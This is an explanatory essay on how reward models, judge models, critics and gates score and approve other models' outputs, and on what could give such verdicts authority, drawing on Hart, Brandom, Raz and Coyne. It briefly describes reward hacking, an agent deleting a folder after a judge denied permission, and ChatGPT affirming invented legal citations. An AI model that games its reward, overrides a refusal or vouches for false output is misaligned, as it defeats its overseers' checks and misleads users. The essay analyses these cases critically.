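# The Authority of AI Judges, Reward Models and Critics over Other Models' Outputs

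## How AI models score, criticise and approve other models' work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more text than people could read and mark, so developers use other language models to do much of the marking. One model writes an answer, and another scores it, compares it with a rival answer, lists its mistakes, or decides whether it may reach a user. Each of these assessments is a verdict. The standard is what the verdict should be based on, which may be a fact, a written principle or the preferences of some group of people.

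Before chatbots, researchers who built translation and summarisation systems scored an output by the words it shared with a reference text, and some trained their systems to raise that score. Gehrmann recalls in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) that systems trained this way produced clumsy text that scored well. Training on human preferences began in 2017 with games and robotics and reached text summaries in 2020. Gehrmann complains that the people who build scores for training and the people who build scores for monitoring do the same job but rarely read each other's work. Fewer than 10% of the citations he counted cross between the two fields.

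### One answer in four roles

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache while on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. In answer A, the chatbot advises against it because the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests paracetamol instead.

A typical reward model scores an answer with a single number, such as 2.1, without an explanation. It is a language model with one extra layer that converts the model's internal representation of the question and answer into that score, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues describe in *Generative Reward Models* (2024).

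A judge model is a language model prompted or further trained to assess an output. Most commonly, it receives a question Q and two responses, R1 and R2, and returns a verdict V, with or without an explanation C. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as (Q, R1, R2) → (C, V). A judge can also rate a single response from 1 to 5, or answer yes or no to whether it is appropriate.

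A critic model describes the faults in an answer. It might note that answer A leaves out the warning signs of bleeding, and that regular use of paracetamol can itself strengthen warfarin's effect. A person may read the criticism, or the chatbot may use it to revise its answer. A further step can convert the criticism into a score, and developers call a model that works this way a generative reward model. The written reasons deserve some caution. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) splits the output of such a model into a critique and an outcome, and points out that training usually supervises only the outcome. A model can therefore pick the right answer for a bad reason without being penalised in training.

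Finally, the gate is a rule in the surrounding software that uses the assessment to deliver or block an answer. It might deliver answers that score above 1.5 or that the judge marks "pass", including Answer A, and block the rest.

### How a reward model comes by its scores

The score of 2.1 comes from a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) describes its four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, human annotators rank possible outputs. If several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model to the results, and uses that model's scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

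Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from hidden strengths: item i has strength p(i), and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the formula becomes

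P(y1 preferred to y0) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y0)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If answer A scores 2.1 and answer B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77. These scores predict that a rater from the pool would choose A over B about 77 times in 100.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each choice is −log P, which is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the adjustment brings the two scores closer together.

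Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 would fit the raters' choices equally well, and the offset could vary from one question to the next. So 2.1 is not an amount of medical quality. A gate that passes everything above 1.5 needs a fixed zero point, which the developer has to establish by some other means because the comparisons don't provide one. Mahan and colleagues make the general point when they call the reward-modelling objective underconstrained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the method combines their answers, so the score is not a neutral measure of what people prefer.

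The last step uses the score to change the language model. In words: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it started. In symbols:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a question, y is an answer from the model π, and π_ref is a copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers π gives. The developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. If training has raised the probability of answer A from 1% to 4%, the log ratio is log 4, about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty deducts 0.14 from a reward of 2.1. Developers include the penalty because a model trained to maximise reward tends to find answers that score well without being good, a failure they call reward hacking.

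In the exact solution to this objective, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(1.2/β). With β at 1, the factor is 3.3, which matches the 77-to-23 odds among the raters. With β at 0.1, it is about 160,000. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can still make the model favour A almost every time, even though nearly a quarter of raters would prefer B.

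### Written principles and rubrics in place of raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes them instead. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to 2022 work at the AI developer Anthropic, in which a model supplied the labels for harmlessness and people supplied those for helpfulness. Anthropic's version is called Constitutional AI, after the list of written principles, or constitution, that the model applies. In the other half of the technique, the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training (Fortune, 2026).

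The instruction for such a comparison can be short. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model receives the full text of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, followed by a prompt and several candidate responses. It must explain in two or three sentences which response is best according to the constitution's principles, and end with that response's number. In the warfarin case, the model would have to use a document about values and character to choose between two pieces of advice on painkillers. The principles are clearly relevant because they concern honesty and harm, but the model must largely decide how to apply them.

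Rubric grading leaves the judge less to decide. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. The sample items in *AMARIS* (2026) give +1 for acknowledging the user's premise and −2 for sycophancy. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives the question, the response and a single criterion, and returns yes, part or no. The weighted sum over all criteria becomes the reward. A rubric for the warfarin question might give 3 points for a warning about bleeding, 2 for advice to consult a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for naming the signs of bleeding. Answer A would earn only the first 3 of these 7 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), whose training sets include medical questions, instead gives the judge the whole rubric at once and has it return one yes-or-no verdict per item.

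A rubric shows the reasons for a score, which a bare number such as 2.1 does not, but someone has to write its criteria. HealthBench, a collection of health questions, comes with rubrics written by human experts. *Rubricon* (2026) used 1,204 HealthBench prompts to train a model on automatically generated rubrics, then checked the result against the experts' rubrics on 500 held-out prompts, so people still set the final standard. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model under training also writes the rubrics for its own further training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge to reproduce the median mark that several frontier models gave on each criterion, so the reference label, the answer used to check the judge's verdict, is itself a verdict by models.

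### What developers report about their own training

Developers often use no judge when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. The program runs the code or compares the final result with the known one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with demonstrating how much such checks can achieve. No such check exists for the warfarin answer, and the technical reports of 2026 describe heavy use of models as judges for similar tasks.

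*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models, which output only a number, with rubrics and a generative reward model. The model under training acts as that reward model, so it learns to answer and to judge answers at the same time, with only a small set of human annotations. The report describes the resulting scores as highly robust but gives no figure alongside that claim.

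*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, combines rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models. Rules give precise signals but cover little. Scalar reward models are efficient and give steady scores, but the model being trained can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models resist this better, but their scores vary more. Zhipu also added answers by human experts as examples of style, because it had noticed that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic prose. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from a third Chinese developer, StepFun, describes a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and a separate judge that scores research reports against a rubric. StepFun used models to check answers even in science and mathematics, where they beat a standard answer-matching program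 by 2.0% on average.

Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its constitution had become even more central to training, and that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus. Models also contributed to the constitution itself. The title page of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, names "several Claude models" among the authors.

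An outsider can learn from accounts like these which methods a company uses, but little about how much of the training signal each method supplies. The accounts do support the limited conclusion that, for open-ended work, several leading developers now get a substantial part of their verdicts from language models. People mostly contribute earlier in the process, by writing principles, rubrics and example answers and by providing a modest number of labels.

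### Changing the model and permitting the output

A verdict on a model's output can affect the model itself or only that output. In training, the person who asked about warfarin never sees the score of 2.1. The score is used to adjust the model's parameters, which changes the answers it later gives other people about other drugs. A gate leaves the model unchanged and determines what happens to one answer or action. If a gate wrongly blocks answer A, one user goes without it, and a log can record the block. If a reward model wrongly favours answer B, the error is spread across the parameters, and nothing in a later answer would let an investigator trace it back to that error.

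Singh and colleagues note that the same evaluators serve as reward models during training and as verifiers once a model is answering questions. Zhong and colleagues list intermediate uses. A reward model can pick the best of several drafts for delivery, determine partway through a draft whether to use a stronger model, or select which answers go into the next round of training data. Selecting training data involves accepting or rejecting answers, but it also works like a reward because the accepted answers change the model.

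Approval can also apply to a whole model. Before a release, developers run tests and publish the results in a system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic's card for that model consists mostly of Claude evaluating Claude. This is a critic's reading, but verdicts used this way have larger stakes than a verdict on any single answer about painkillers.

### What entitles a verdict to settle the matter

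All these arrangements treat the verdict as final. The training algorithm uses the score of 2.1 to adjust the parameters, and the software compares 2.1 with 1.5 and releases the answer. Neither step checks whether the reward model was right about warfarin or whether it should have been the one to decide. What justifies treating its verdict as final?

One possible ground is epistemic authority, which a judge has when its reliability gives others reason to believe what it says. If a judge model had a long record of agreeing with pharmacists about drug interactions, its preference for A would be evidence that A is the safer advice. Practical authority gives others reason to act on a decision because of who made it, even if they disagree with it. Coyne makes this distinction for human annotators. As sources of evidence, they give developers reasons through what they say, whereas as authorities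 they would give reasons through who they are, for instance as representatives of the public. He doubts that a lone annotator has practical authority simply by being an annotator.

Authority is legitimate when it is rightly held and rightly exercised. A verdict is final when no later step in the procedure can overturn it, whether or not it is correct. A developer can make a verdict final by leaving out any appeal, but showing that a judge is reliable requires evidence, and showing that it has a right to decide requires an argument about who gave it that right. If a system treats a verdict as settling the matter, although nobody has shown an independent ground for doing so, the verdict's authority is only assumed. If answer B had scored 2.1 and answer A 0.9, the same training algorithm would have pushed the chatbot towards telling people on warfarin that ibuprofen is usually fine.

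## Philosophical argument: what makes a verdict authoritative

A verdict can settle a matter and still be wrong. Philosophers of law have long studied this because every legal system has a highest court whose mistakes no other court can correct. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained it by comparing judges to the scorer of a game.

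### Hart's scorer

Hart begins with players who keep the score themselves. They know the scoring rule, mostly apply it honestly, and usually agree. Then they appoint an official scorer and make the scorer's rulings final. Even if the scorer is careless, drunk or dishonest and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, whatever the players think.

Real sports work this way too. Two officials keep score at a squash match. When a player complained of losing two fairly won points, Rod Symington, of the World Squash Federation's referees and rules committee, answered that if the officials' score sheets differ, the referee's prevails, "even if she is wrong".

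Hart argues that a scorer's rulings are final but not infallible. The scorer has to apply the same scoring rule that the players applied before there was a scorer, and that rule has a core of settled meaning, which the scorer can get wrong. Hart therefore accepts "the score is what the scorer says it is" as a statement about who has the last word, but not as a statement of the scoring rule.

If the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to award, the players are in a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Its scorer never makes a mistake, because there is no separate rule to misapply. A cricket player who says "that was a run" is applying the scoring rule unofficially, but in scorer's discretion the same remark could only be a prediction of what the scorer will do.

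One game can turn into the other. Players are still playing cricket after a few bad rulings, but not if such rulings become frequent and the players go on accepting them. Hart doesn't say how many bad rulings this takes. For courts, he names two signs that a rule still binds the judges: most comply with it, and when one departs from it, the others treat that as wrong even if they can't reverse the decision.

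An appeal to a higher official would catch some errors, but appeals must end with somebody, and that person can also be mistaken or corrupt. The same holds for a second judge model that checks the first, because the final decision then rests with the second model.

### Where the standard runs out

A rule has a settled core and an uncertain fringe, which Hart calls open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule wanted peace and quiet, but they never considered whether to sacrifice some of it for children at play. Whoever decides the case has to make that choice, and doing so makes the rule's aim more definite.

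This choice need not be arbitrary. In *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Shaw analyses a text that Hart wrote at Harvard in 1956. In it, Hart describes discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding that falls between applying a definite rule and choosing at will.

*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) explains that Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, distinguished three senses of "discretion". Officials may have discretion because applying their standard takes judgement, because nobody can review their decision, or because the authority above them has set no standard that binds them. Dworkin calls only the last of these strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol must use judgement, but he would have strong discretion only if he could pick any five, and even then he should choose sensibly. Dworkin claimed that Hart's theory gives judges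 strong discretion. Shiner replies that the military example doesn't carry over, because courts often follow precedents set by earlier courts of the same rank and have no superior like the sergeant's lieutenant.

Dworkin's distinctions are useful for judge models because people can easily confuse a lack of review with a lack of standards. A reward model whose scores go straight into training faces no review, but it may still have a standard to meet. How far that standard determines the verdict depends on the instruction. A rubric that gives 3 points for a warning about bleeding is close to Dworkin's example of an order to pick the most experienced men. An instruction to pick the better answer, with no criteria, is closer to his example of an order to "pick any five".

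### Which game an unchecked training run plays

Suppose again that answer B, the bad advice about ibuprofen, scores 2.1 and answer A scores 0.9, this time in a training run where nobody checks the reward model. The algorithm makes the bad advice more likely. Like the players who saw that the batsman never moved, a pharmacist can see the mistake but can't change the result by objecting.

So far this establishes only that the score is final, as a scorer's ruling is in cricket. The training run would be scorer's discretion if no standard could make 2.1 the wrong score. Developers evidently think there is such a standard, because their complaints about reward hacking would make no sense if a good answer were simply a high-scoring one.

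But good intentions don't meet Hart's conditions. If nobody checks the run, nobody knows whether the reward model mostly complies with the standard, and nobody can object when it doesn't. The run could turn into scorer's discretion without anyone deciding it should. The developers would still describe it as training for sound medical advice, much as Hart's players might still call their game cricket.

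Training also makes this change easier than it is in sport. A reward model that overrates answer B makes the chatbot produce such answers more often, which gives the reward model more occasions to overrate them, whereas a cricket scorer who awards a false run doesn't train the batsmen to play differently. Hart's limit depends on how frequent the errors are, and here each accepted error tends to make further errors more frequent.

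One remedy that does not require an appeal against every score is to have pharmacists mark a sample of the high-scoring answers. If the pharmacists found too many bad answers, the developer could stop the run or correct the reward model. The scores would remain final within the run, but someone would be treating the bad scores as errors.

### Why reward cannot create its own standard

Hart takes the scoring rule as given. Someone who trains models might go further and say that reward creates the standard, so that correct conduct is whatever gets rewarded. The philosopher Robert Brandom examines this idea in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), after rejecting two others.

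Brandom takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein a regress argument against the view that acting correctly means following an explicit rule. People can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so they would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on.

The other view equates correct conduct with regular conduct, but any finite stretch of conduct fits many patterns. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B, and make similar choices in 500 other cases. Their choices may fit all three of the patterns "prefer the safer drug", "prefer answers that mention bleeding" and "prefer the more cautious tone". A new answer can break one of these patterns and fit another, so regularity alone doesn't determine whether it is a mistake.

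Brandom objects to explaining correct conduct by rewards and punishments, even though they seem to single out one pattern as the right one, because people can also reward correctly or incorrectly. A trainer who gives a dog a biscuit for biting the postman has rewarded the wrong act. Defining correct conduct as what people *correctly* reward assumes the norm that the definition was meant to explain, while defining it as whatever they in fact reward implies that they can never reward the wrong thing.

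In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary each time a certain private sensation returns. The man can judge only by his impression at that moment whether it is the same sensation. Wittgenstein writes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that the word "right" has no use there. The word would also have no use for a reward model's score if the only test of that score were the score itself.

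Having a second party correct the rewarder does not establish what the rewarder ought to have rewarded. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model corrects the chatbot, a loss function corrects the reward model when it departs from the raters' choices, and guidelines and quality checks correct the raters. At every level we can still ask whether the correction was right, and adding another level only adds another fact about what somebody rewarded.

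Brandom accepts that norms go all the way down, and that explicit norms rest on norms already implicit in what people do. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that these implicit norms neither stop the regress of rules nor amount to more than regular behaviour. *Implicit Norms* (Salis, 2019) defends Brandom against her. If Hattiangadi is right, Brandom's alternative fails too, but that wouldn't rescue the idea that reward creates correctness.

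The argument does not settle whether reward can teach a model to behave well, which is a question for experiments. It does rule out using a score alone to justify calling an answer correct. A developer who says that answer A is correct because it scored 2.1 still has to explain why 2.1 was the right score.

In *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, MacFarlane (2009) examines Brandom's description of conversation as a game in which everyone keeps track of what the others have claimed and are entitled to claim. Speakers are penalized for holding claims they aren't entitled to, however they came to hold them. MacFarlane concludes that the game can't contain norms for inferring, because those would need penalties that depend on how a speaker reached a conclusion. Training that scores only final answers has the same limit. A chatbot that recommends paracetamol to everyone earns the same score as one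 that recommends it after taking the user's warfarin into account.

### Beatings, permissions and gates

Brandom distinguishes two ways of punishing someone. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. The others might beat an offender with sticks or bar the offender from the weekly festival. An observer could describe the beating without mentioning norms, as a series of blows that makes people less likely to enter without a leaf. The ban is different because it is itself a change in what the offender may do.

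Reward in training seems to correspond to the beating, and approval to the permission. The first half of the comparison holds up well. An engineer can describe the whole effect of a reward without mentioning what anyone may do, because the score enters a formula that changes the model's parameters. Many training algorithms subtract the average score for a group of answers, so whether a score encourages or discourages an answer depends on the other scores in the group. If the answers to the warfarin question average 2.5, a score of 2.1 makes answer A less likely.

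Approval fits the comparison less well. Someone barred from the festival could still walk in, and the others would treat this as a further offence. A gate that doesn't send answer A can't be defied in this way, so it is more like a locked door than a ban. The comparison works better for an AI agent, a model that uses software tools on someone's behalf. Suppose a judge model refuses an agent permission to delete a folder, but the agent still has the technical access to delete it. If the agent does so anyway, the deletion is a breach, and the operator may withdraw other permissions.

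A "fail" from a gate may mean only that an answer hasn't met the conditions for delivery, because a refusal isn't always a punishment. Mitchell Berman points out in his blog series *Let ’em Play* that a baseball umpire who calls a pitch a "ball" isn't penalising the pitcher for an offence, although the pitcher would have preferred a strike. Hart used the same point against the theory that law consists of commands backed by threats.

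The same judge model's verdict can serve as a reward or as a permission, depending on how a system uses it. An algorithm is enough to apply a reward, but permission has to come from someone with the power to grant it. When a judge model lets an agent delete a folder, it only exercises a power that belongs to the folder's owner or to someone acting for the owner.

### Raz and the developer who defers

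In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second will probably act better on the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons without help. He called this the normal justification thesis. The directives should be based on those same reasons and, once issued, should replace them in the second person's deliberation. Raz's example is an arbitrator. Both sides agree to accept the arbitrator's decision, and either would defeat the purpose by obeying only when the decision seemed right.

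The thesis can support a judge model's authority over a developer. The developer already has reasons to keep people on warfarin safe. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons between two answers, the developer's staff would identify the safer one 80 times and the judge 90 times, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 26 cases, with the judge right in 18 and the staff in 8. If the staff overrule the judge every time they disagree, the developer gets 80 correct choices. If they overrule it in a random half of these cases, the expected total is 85. They do better than 90 only if they can tell where the judge is likely to be wrong.

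This is a good argument for leaving the judge's verdicts alone, but only if the figures are right. The 90 has to come from comparisons like those the judge will make in use, but training changes the answers the judge sees. The argument also covers only one subject at a time. A judge that is more accurate than the staff about drug interactions may be less accurate about how to talk to a frightened patient. Raz also allows that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. What values a chatbot should promote may be one of those matters.

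Raz's thesis also has to be applied separately to each person or thing that is supposed to be under the authority. If the developer benefits from following the judge, the developer has a reason to defer to it, but that doesn't show that the judged model has one. The thesis concerns someone who has reasons, accepts a directive, and tries to follow it. An algorithm can change the chatbot's parameters without the chatbot accepting any directive. Even if the chatbot did have reasons of its own, someone would have to show that it acts on them better because of the judge, and the figures for the staff don't measure that.

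A critic model comes closer to having authority over the chatbot, because the chatbot can follow or ignore its criticism. If the critic writes that answer A leaves out the warning signs of bleeding, the chatbot receives this as text and may revise the answer or leave it as it is. But the reasons for following the criticism still seem to belong to the developer and the patient.

In another essay, *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), Raz sets two conditions that anything capable of authority must meet. People must be able to identify a directive without reopening the question it is meant to settle, and someone must at least present it as their view of what its subjects ought to do. A reward model's score of 2.1 easily meets the first condition, but it is much harder to say whose view the score is. The model was fitted to many raters' choices, and perhaps none of them would have given the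 answer that score.

### Authority from other judges

One reply is that these doubts rest on expecting too much of a single verdict. On this view, authority comes from belonging to a practice whose members hold one another to account. Brandom develops this idea from Hegel in *Reason in Philosophy* (2009), where authority of this kind needs recognition from both sides. For example, a person can choose whom to regard as good chess players, but those players then decide whether that person counts as one of them.

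His main example is a judge in a common-law system, where courts build up much of the law by deciding cases. The judge has to justify today's decision by past ones, and so is answerable to earlier judges. But the judge also decides which past decisions matter and what they meant. Later judges will do the same to this decision and may reject it, so no judge's decision is permanently final. Each judge thus has authority over the content of the law and is responsible to others for using that authority well.

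Developers train new judge models on the verdicts of older ones, but this doesn't create such a series if the new judge merely reproduces the old scores without interpreting them. In Hart's account of precedent, a court that departs from an earlier case must find a relevant difference between the two cases. A developer could imitate this practice by keeping a record of verdicts with reasons, requiring each new judge to cite earlier verdicts, and letting later judges or people overturn them. Reward models that output only a number don't take part in any such practice.

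The relation between an AI judge and the model it judges is even less mutual. A chatbot in training can't reject its reward model's authority, and the reward model isn't accountable to the chatbot. Recognition of that authority would have to come from the developers, who can replace the judge, and from other people who might contest its verdicts.

The theory itself also has a problem. Wu (2022), in the undergraduate honours thesis *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, argues that if a community's assessments create the norms, Brandom has to explain how the whole community could be wrong. Otherwise, whatever the community takes to be correct is correct, and it is no better off than Wittgenstein's lone diarist. Wu thinks Brandom secures a weak kind of objectivity, but only in a way that is inconsistent with the rest of his approach. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative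 Facts*, Brandom reports a similar doubt from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For drug advice, the danger is that ten judge models could cite one another's verdicts for years and all be wrong about ibuprofen.

Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes that a single score has no authority on its own, and that even a community of judges needs some contact with the facts.

### The judge as an instrument

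A more practical reply is that a judge model doesn't need authority if it is a measuring instrument. Like a thermometer, it would only need to be accurate.

Brandom would partly agree. As Wu recounts, he says a person who reports a fact differs from a thermometer, or from a parrot trained to say "It is red" when it sees red things, because the person can give reasons for the claim and draw conclusions from it. In Brandom's lectures *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), making a claim means using one's authority to make oneself responsible. A thermometer takes on no responsibility when it shows 39 °C. Brandom leaves open whether engineers could one day build an artefact that can take on responsibility.

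The reply works best where there is something independent to measure. Ibuprofen either raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin or it doesn't, and researchers can test a judge's verdicts against clinical evidence. The reply is less convincing for a verdict such as "the more helpful answer". Some of these comparisons are like the toy car in the park, because nobody has yet decided what the standard requires. The judge will still produce a score, and a developer who treats that score as a measurement accepts a choice about the standard that no person has considered.

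An accurate reading also doesn't determine what to do about it. A thermometer may show 39 °C, but the hospital decides that patients with that temperature need a doctor. Similarly, a judge model may score an answer 2.1, but the developer sets the passing threshold at 1.5. The instrument reply therefore can't support the claim that the judge has practical authority. The developer has that authority, and is to blame if the threshold is badly chosen. The developer still has a reason to rely on a judge that is more accurate than its own staff, which is close to what Raz's thesis established.

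### Can an optimised system follow a norm at all?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) goes further and argues that models trained with human feedback can only ever be instruments. Sarma compares a witness with a recording of the same event. Both may accurately place the defendant at the scene, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth and can break it. The paper's leading example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief with invented citations from ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its answer was yes. In effect, they used the model as a judge of its own output and treated its verdict as testimony.

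According to Sarma, a system that responds to norms must meet two conditions. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain can compensate for crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, because continuing is impermissible, even if it has the highest expected value. Sarma gives the example of a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm, and who breaks off while the autopilot keeps optimising with bad data.

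Sarma argues that training with human feedback excludes both conditions. Gradient descent needs a single number to optimize, so the reward model has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety into one score. The language model then learns to produce whatever scores highly, and no part of it is outside this process and able to stop it.

Under the training objective, a finite deduction from an answer's score can make the answer extremely unlikely but can't rule it out. Suppose a forbidden answer scores 5 points below an acceptable one, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.1. In the exact solution, training multiplies the odds of the forbidden answer relative to the acceptable one by e^(−5/0.1), or about 2 × 10^(−22). In practice, a user would never see it. But its probability is still not zero, and enough points for other qualities could outweigh the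 deduction.

Sarma's argument is weaker where it moves from the training to the trained model. A deployed chatbot runs text through fixed parameters without first calculating a reward, and training could have produced parameters that work like a flat prohibition. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who can treat a boundary as absolute. Sarma distinguishes agents that use optimisation from systems that consist only of optimisation, and puts language models in the second group, but the objection disputes that they belong there.

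Hart would also have looked for different evidence. A skilled chess player often moves without thinking of the rules, while a baby may push a piece to a legal square by accident. For Hart, the difference lies in the player's behaviour rather than in a mechanism. The player will justify the move by the rules if challenged, and criticises illegal moves, including their own. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom likewise describes rationality as a practical ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. A researcher could test a judge model this way by challenging its verdict with a good reason and then with a bad one, and seeing which changes the verdict. Hart warns that human judges sometimes decide on a hunch and add a rule afterwards for show, and that tests for this are fallible. The risk of being fooled is presumably greater with a model that has learned from a vast amount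 of human justification.

Even if Sarma is right, judge models could still be accurate, just as a recording can be more reliable than a witness, and a developer could still rely on them for Raz's reasons. Sarma's argument would also imply that the judged model can't be subject to a norm, just as the judge can't apply one. Only people could then answer for a verdict, and Sarma doubts that they will remain capable of doing so. Sarma predicts that professionals who have to check a model's outputs against targets will themselves be reduced to checking criteria. The argument about optimisation can't establish this prediction about workplaces.

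## Political argument: who could give a judge model its standing

A judge model with no authority of its own might still act for someone who has authority, as a tax clerk acts for the legislature that passed the tax law. It could act for the developer, for experts on the subject or for the public. Coyne asks whom human annotators act for when they rank a chatbot's outputs and distinguishes three roles they might play.

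### Extension, evidence and authority

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators give the answers the designers would give if they had time to read every output. The designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 project InstructGPT this way, as aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

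In the evidence role, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who disregard good evidence act irrationally, even though the product is theirs.

In the authority role, annotators settle a question because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree. He thinks annotators could acquire this standing if they were a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agreed to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that annotators answer to the designers who set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself, and that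 a company could likewise avoid interfering once annotation begins.

Each role requires a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with other annotators | A yes or no is usually enough |
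| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare annotators with one another | A yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "As a representative of the community, how would you weigh these values?" | Neither comparison is suitable | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

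For questions of fact, majority voting has a mathematical justification that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. When annotators disagree about a fact, somebody is wrong. But if 60% of a community finds a joke offensive and 40% doesn't, a representative sample will disagree too. A developer who removed annotators until the rest agreed would have a less accurate picture of the community's views.

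Coyne argues that annotators cannot coherently serve both as an extension of the designers' judgment and as an authority representing the public. That authority depends on independence from the designers, but extension requires the designers to select, train and overrule annotators in ways that remove this independence. Suppose the designers would let a chatbot joke about religion, and 60% of a random panel agrees. If the designers dismiss the other 40% for poor agreement, the panel becomes unanimous, but only because the designers chose who stayed.

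Other combinations can work. If designers want whatever pharmacists would recommend, then extending the designers' judgment means finding out what pharmacists know. Evidence is also compatible with authority. Following the philosopher David Estlund, Coyne gives the example of juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

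The right role depends on the question. For Coyne, medication doses call for evidence about facts, and offensiveness calls for evidence about a community's views. Designers can decide the tone of voice, since it is their product, while political controversies call for authority. He therefore recommends separate procedures for separate qualities instead of one ranking for everything. He acknowledges that somebody must still decide how much each quality counts, and that this decision raises the same question about roles.

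### Which roles a judge model can play

Coyne discusses AI judges only briefly. When designers write principles and a model applies them, as in constitutional training, he finds that the principles extend the designers' judgment. The model learned what a word such as "harmful" means from its training text, so its verdicts are also a kind of evidence about how people use the word. He adds that the model's contribution might instead resemble authority, depending on what it draws on. He notes that mixing extension, evidence and authority is often incoherent among human annotators.

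He doesn't apply his four design questions to the judge model itself, but most of the answers apply there too. A developer who wants a judge to extend its own judgment should test it against its own labels and replace it when its verdicts diverge from them. A judge of drug advice should be tested against pharmacists' judgments or clinical evidence. Taking a majority among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and five runs of the same model may well all make the same one.

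If a judge model is supposed to represent a community's views, the percentage of people who prefer each answer matters. A reward model's scores can preserve those percentages, but training on the scores can still lead the chatbot to give one answer almost every time, as if the raters had been unanimous.

A judge model can't meet Coyne's conditions for authority by itself. It isn't a randomly chosen member of the public, and it doesn't have to live under the rules it applies. The developer whose product it judges also chose it and can retrain it after an unwelcome verdict. The developer could promise not to interfere, as a government does with an independent agency, but that would satisfy only the condition of consent.

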